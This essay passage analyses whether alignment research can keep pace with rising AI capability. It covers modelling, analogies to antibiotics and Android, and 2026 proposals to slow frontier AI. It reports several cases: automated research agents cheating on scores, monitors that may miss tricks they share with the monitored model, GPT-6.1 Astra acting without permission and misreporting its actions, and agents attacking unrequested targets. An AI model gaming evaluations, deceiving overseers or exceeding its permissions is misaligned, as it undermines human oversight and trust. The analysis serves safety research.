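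Bowkis and colleagues expect errors made by AI systems doing research to be harder to find than errors made by people. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. The systems also make mistakes that no person would make, and because they share training data and methods, they may all make the same one. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%.

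Undetected errors weaken the fixed-target model as well. In the model, if half the automated research were worthless, effective effort would halve and the chance of success would fall by only 5 percentage points. But the model assumes that people recognise success when they reach it. A company that wrongly believes it has aligned a system will stop working on the problem and deploy the system. In most fields, later experience corrects such a mistake, but here the first clear sign could be a catastrophe.

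### What laboratories reported in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether AI could help alignment researchers as much as it helps the people who build new models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the study behind that article by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported that AI agents had outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

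A larger study followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to fix, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each on a small model for about 30 minutes and shared their results. Each score combined three to five public benchmarks, and a method got no credit unless it improved all of them. The agents could not copy answers from stronger models, and any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities was disqualified.

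The best methods reduced all ten failures. They worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is more evidence that the results carry over. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour, while Anthropic paid its human participants $150.

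The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. The 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not test or improve it. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, so it was partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. Starting from a human idea did not change the agents' scores.

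Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. But the monitors that looked for cheating also used Claude Opus 4.8, and a model may overlook tricks that it would use itself. An earlier version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. Carlsmith also considers these the easier case, as do Bowkis and colleagues.

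In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples.

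This is the closest anyone has come to testing the plan in which each generation aligns the next, but the capability gap between the two models was small. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch's index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, a difference of about seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The early version had also already been trained on some alignment-related data, and the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

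Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow as the failures become harder. Some failures may appear only after a system has worked for days, so one test could take as long as hundreds of today's tests. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where researchers get feedback more easily. In the model, gamma would be lower for alignment than for AI research in general.

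Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model, released on 22 September, got the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated audit. It was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its instructions or do things that are hard to reverse. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, without the extra safeguards used in practice, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of tests.

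Meanwhile, Anthropic became more worried about catastrophic harm from misalignment. In June, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On 1 September, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the rating to low, and Opus 5.5 was also rated low. Anthropic said that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The rating rose even though audit scores kept improving over the summer, which suggests that the audits did not capture everything that matters.

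Higher stakes could have the same effect. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes more capable models as better aligned, but not by enough to match the greater damage they could do. This is an intuition, as the words "fake graphs" in the title indicate. If the acceptable failure rate has to fall as systems become more powerful, the first premise can be true even when every new model behaves better than the last.

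The clearest recent case of a newer model behaving worse is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October but shelved in September after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

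One cause of the decline may be a conflict between training a model to persist and training it to respect permissions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. A model trained to get past obstacles may treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause. These articles all rely on one Wall Street Journal report and give no test scores, so nobody outside the company can judge how large the decline was.

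One failed release doesn't establish a trend, especially since Anthropic had reported its best audit results six days earlier. The two cases suggest that alignment depends heavily on how a company trains its models, as well as on how capable they are. It may also depend on how people use them. A study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

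### What nobody has measured

No published series appears to measure how much effort alignment takes at each level of capability. Epoch's index tracks capability, and audit scores track how well models behave after training. Neither measures how much work it took to produce that behavior, so beta can't be estimated from the two together.

A company could produce such a series by setting a fixed standard and recording the work needed to bring each new model up to it. It could also apply last year's methods unchanged to this year's model to see how much carries over. The first entry could come from Chen and colleagues' experiment with Opus 4.8, which took about 60 hours and 2,400 examples to reach 65%. The test would have to remain equally demanding, but models may learn to recognise it, and tests can become too easy. Zvi complains in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's tests of autonomy have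 become too easy, so that its conclusions now rest on impressions.

There is slightly more evidence about gamma. Leike reports that in an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools, which implies the tools made each person 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. Leike says people still wrote most research code by hand at the start of 2025, so much of the gain probably came within a year. Gamma would then be between 0.15 and 0.4. The field would be falling behind if beta were 1, but gaining if beta were only 0.1.

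These figures are very rough, because the managers were stating a preference and the tools have improved since then. But Anthropic's later measurements don't suggest a huge change. In September 2026 it found no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development that it could attribute to AI, and judged Opus 5.5 to be far from able to replace its researchers. The $4 agents suggest a much higher gamma for problems with good benchmarks. If so, the average will depend on how much of alignment research can be turned into such problems.

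### Does alignment research speed up AI?

The second premise, that capability grows whatever alignment researchers do, is only approximately true. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment problems, so solving them would let the company release a more capable model. More generally, customers can give longer and more valuable tasks to a system that reliably follows instructions.

Methods for automating alignment research can also speed up other research. Agents that can raise safety scores by trying hundreds of training methods could presumably raise other scores the same way. Carlsmith points out that evaluation problems also slow the automation of capability research. He finds this reassuring because it gives companies strong reasons to solve them. But solving them would remove an obstacle to faster capability growth as well as to better alignment.

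To see how much this matters, suppose that increasing alignment work by 1% raises capability by eta per cent at every date. Difficulty then rises by beta × eta per cent and productivity by gamma × eta per cent, so the response elasticity is

alpha = (beta − gamma) × eta.

With beta at 1, gamma at 0.5 and eta at 0.2, alpha is 0.1, and each doubling of the programme adds 4.5 percentage points instead of 5. Eta would have to be 2 to cancel the benefit, which means that doubling alignment work would quadruple AI capability. If gamma is greater than beta, alpha is negative, and the acceleration improves the chance of success at a given date.

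Faster AI progress sets alignment back more if alignment has to succeed by the time AI reaches a certain level, because it then also leaves researchers less time. The type of alignment research therefore matters, since it can affect the pace of progress. Work that companies need before they can sell a model probably brings more powerful systems closer, while tests that reveal a hidden fault may delay a release.

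## Slowing the target instead of chasing it

With a fixed target, a funder can improve the odds only by paying for more work on a solution. If the target moves, the funder can also pay to slow it down. A company can stop other departments from adding to its old software while the migration team works, and hospitals can keep an antibiotic effective for longer while chemists look for the next one.

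### What slowing is worth

The models for growth, upkeep, wear-out and response each imply a rate at which slowing can replace chasing. (No published source appears to compare these rates. They are worked out here from the same premises as before, as are later figures with no named source.)

When difficulty grows exponentially and spending is constant, effective effort depends in the long run only on r/g, whether old work keeps its share or its absolute amount. Halving g therefore eventually raises the chance of success exactly as much as doubling resources does, which is 5 percentage points with the usual range of difficulties. Doubling the staff adds those 5 points from the beginning, while the benefit of halving g takes time to appear. With r at 100, g at 0.25 and old work keeping its share, halving g adds 1.6 points to the chance of success within four years, 3.2 within ten and 4.4 within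 twenty.

Slowing can be the better choice when the deadline is fixed. Halving g halves the number of times difficulty doubles before the deadline, which adds 9 points if the deadline is ten years away. It beats doubling the staff if the deadline is more than five and a half years away, because difficulty would otherwise more than quadruple by then.

Under upkeep, progress depends on r − c, so reducing c by one researcher helps as much as hiring one. In the field where 80 of 100 researchers were busy with upkeep, a method that saved ten people's work would add the same 2.9 points as ten new staff. If running the method took three people, it would still free seven researchers.

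When solutions wear out, the average number that still work is λ/δ, so halving δ, the rate at which each one wears out, raises that average as much as doubling λ, the rate at which new ones arrive. In the antibiotic example, either change cuts the chance of having no working drug at a given time to 1.8%. If δ halves, periods without a working drug last five years on average and come about every 273 years. If λ doubles, they last half as long but come twice as often.

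Lowering alpha raises the return on every later unit of work against opponents who respond. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25 makes each unit worth 50% more. For a defender who has done 1,000 researcher-years of work, the cut also adds 12.5 percentage points to the chance of success, as much as doing 32 times the work at the old alpha. Defenders might be able to lower alpha by keeping their methods secret.

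These rates leave out the effort needed to slow the problem, which depends partly on how many people already work on slowing it. Suppose 1,000 people are trying to solve a growing problem and ten are trying to slow it, and that doubling the ten to 20 would cut g by 10%. One more person trying to slow the problem then adds about 15 times as much to the chance of success as one more person trying to solve it. A funder who counts only research spending would think the problem was crowded and fund something else. The advantage disappears if the extra ten people would cut g by less than about 0.7%, which is possible when nobody knows how to slow the problem.

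### Making drugs last longer

McClure and Day asked whether it is better to develop drugs faster or to slow the evolution of resistance. Ways to slow resistance include drug combinations, better doses, tests that show who needs a drug, and measures that stop infections from spreading.

In McClure and Day's main model, doctors use one drug at a time, and drugs fail faster than new ones arrive, so doctors eventually run out of effective treatment. They measured how much of the time doctors have an effective drug and how long each period of effective treatment lasts. The table applies standard queueing formulas to their malaria figures.

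| Change | Average time between new drugs | Average life of a drug | Time with an effective drug | Average period of effective treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 years | 5 years | 60% | 13 years |
| New drugs arrive two years sooner | 6.3 years | 5 years | 79% | 24 years |
| Drugs last two years longer | 8.3 years | 7 years | 84% | 45 years |
| New drugs arrive 1.4 times as often | 5.9 years | 5 years | 84% | 32 years |

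The last two rows change arrivals and lifespans by the same factor, 1.4. Doctors have an effective drug equally often in both cases, but periods of effective treatment last longer with longer-lasting drugs. This is because, on average, the same number of drugs come into use before treatment runs out, and each one works for longer. McClure and Day found the same ranking in simulations with other patterns of arrival and failure, and when developers worked faster as the reserve ran low.

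Making drugs last two years longer helps more on both measures than making new ones arrive two years sooner, partly because drugs are assumed to fail faster than they arrive. Two years is a larger fraction of the five years a drug lasts than of the 8.3 years between arrivals. In the earlier antibiotic example, a drug arrives every five years and lasts ten. There, shortening the wait between drugs by two years cuts the chance of having no working drug from 13.5% to 3.6%, while making each drug last two years longer cuts it only to 9.1%.

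McClure and Day left out what either approach costs. They note that companies do much of the drug development while public grants may pay for much of the research on resistance, so the same money may not be available for both. If chemists run out of drugs to find, slowing resistance will be the only option.

How much slowing resistance harms patients depends on how doctors do it. If a drug wears out in proportion to how many people take it, it treats the same total number of patients however slowly doctors use it. Refusing it to half of the patients who need it makes it last twice as long but helps no more people. Some patients go untreated today so that others can have the drug later, which makes sense only if the later patients need it more or today's have an alternative. Tests that identify people with viral infections, which antibiotics can't cure, save the drug without depriving anyone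 who needs it. The ratio λ/δ doesn't distinguish between these policies, because it measures how long drugs work, not how many patients they help.

### Fewer new flaws in Android

Software developers can slow their target by introducing fewer flaws. Programs in C and C++ can read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and attackers can use many of these errors to take control. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of these errors before the program runs. Google has used Rust for a growing part of Android, its phone operating system.

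Memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Over the same period, their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% to 24%, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. Google's Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that in 2025 the share dropped below 20% for the first time.

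The total number of flaws in Android fell less sharply than the number of memory flaws. If the counts and the shares cover the same flaws, the total fell from about 293 to about 200, while the number of other flaws roughly doubled. That increase may be because people looked harder for them or because Android grew. Vander Stoep argues that memory flaws matter more than most, since attackers can combine them to get past other defences.

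Google got this result by using safer languages for new code. It didn't have to rewrite Android, because old flaws gradually disappear as people find them. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's own developers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting the lines they deleted. If Rust code contains almost no memory flaws, writing half of the new code in it roughly halves the rate at which developers introduce such flaws. In the long run, this has the same effect on the number remaining as finding and fixing them twice as fast.

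Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 in C and C++. The Rust estimate rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about five million lines of code. People have also had much longer to search the older C and C++ code. But even if the Rust code contained another fifty undiscovered flaws, it would still have only about a hundredth as many per million lines as the C and C++ code.

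This slowdown may even have saved money. Developers spent 25% less time reviewing Rust changes, and they had to undo medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Teams weren't assigned languages at random, so the kind of code they wrote in each could explain some of the difference. But Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size, and many of the developers worked in both languages.

Adding new flaws more slowly doesn't protect anyone from existing ones. In November 2026 Google fixed a critical memory flaw in a C++ file whose copyright notice dates from 2017. An attacker might be able to use the flaw to take over a phone without the owner touching anything. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to get the fix.

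### Proposals to pace AI

Several proposals made in 2026 would slow the growth of AI capabilities to give alignment research time to catch up. The main difficulty is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks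 it was wise not to ask for a slowdown yet, because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is time to act. He also quotes Nate Soares, who objects that security measures and oversight, two of the things the signatories want time for, would be useless against a self-improving superintelligence.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the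 time for alignment.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, but the governments whose cooperation matters most did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", while China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and sets out principles for legislation instead. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, with alignment and security work exempt. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Other companies have not necessarily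 slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Some critics think these steps are far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

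Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has estimated how long each measure would delay the point at which AI can fully automate AI research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay it by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. His model gives only two or three days for the six-week training delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low. All of these are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

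Others object to giving a government agency this much power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep smaller ones out.

### What a delay would buy, and what it would cost

The alignment model gives a rough estimate of how much Amodei's extra year or two would help. Suppose alignment has to succeed before AI becomes dangerous at a capability of 16, which is four years away if capability doubles every year. With gamma at 0.5, a constant staff of 100 would do the equivalent of 866 of today's researcher-years by then. Holding capability just below 16 for a year would add 400 more and raise the chance of success by 2.8 percentage points. Holding it there for two years would raise the chance by 4.7 points. A year's delay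 at today's level would add only 0.8 points, because researchers would have weaker tools.

This supports Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense. He argues that the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, whereas current ones provide plenty of evidence. In the example, a later slowdown helps more only because the tools are better. If later models are also better to study, waiting is worth even more, though people who wait for the most useful moment to slow down may miss it.

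A gain of 3 to 5 points is not a large reduction in risk. Amodei presumably thinks the problem's difficulty is less uncertain than the model assumes. If the possible difficulties spanned two factors of ten instead of six, two extra years would add 14 points to the chance of success. Lifland disagrees with Amodei on this point. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with help from AI, and he believes that very low risk would require many years of slowdown. With difficulties spanning six factors of ten, raising the chance of success by 20 points would take 32 extra years.

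No single company or country can gain that much time alone. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that delays for longer than its lead only changes who reaches the dangerous level first. The same applies to the United States, so even Amodei's year or two would probably require China's cooperation or a longer lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan to protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lifland would rather pause immediately and try to negotiate a deal with China, resuming as slowly as possible if the talks fail.

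Any such deal requires each side to check that the other is slowing down. Even Anthropic's delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date and that new Claude models came out on 9 November as usual. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay to investors in its stock-market filing of 26 October, a month before the essay. Embedded evaluators could help, but Zvi wrote in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that companies were not giving them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

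Slowing down also delays whatever good AI would do. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay.

To weigh this harm, suppose success brings a constant yearly benefit from then on and failure brings none. In the example, the best delay at a capability of 16 is about seven years for someone who discounts future benefits at 2% a year. At 10% it is about three months, and above 11.6% no delay is worthwhile. So people who agree about the risk can still disagree about a slowdown, because some care more about patients who need help soon. Longer delays are justified if failure would be a catastrophe and not just a missed benefit. The calculation also overstates the harm of waiting, since people could keep using existing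 AI systems in medicine.

This assumes that alignment researchers keep working during the delay. If companies moved enough people from capability research to double the alignment staff, a year at the final level would add 800 researcher-years instead of 400. If nobody did extra alignment work, the year would add nothing and patients would still have to wait. Capability researchers may also use the time to improve their methods, so that progress is faster when training resumes. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay amounts to only two or three days because the company's other research continues in the meantime.
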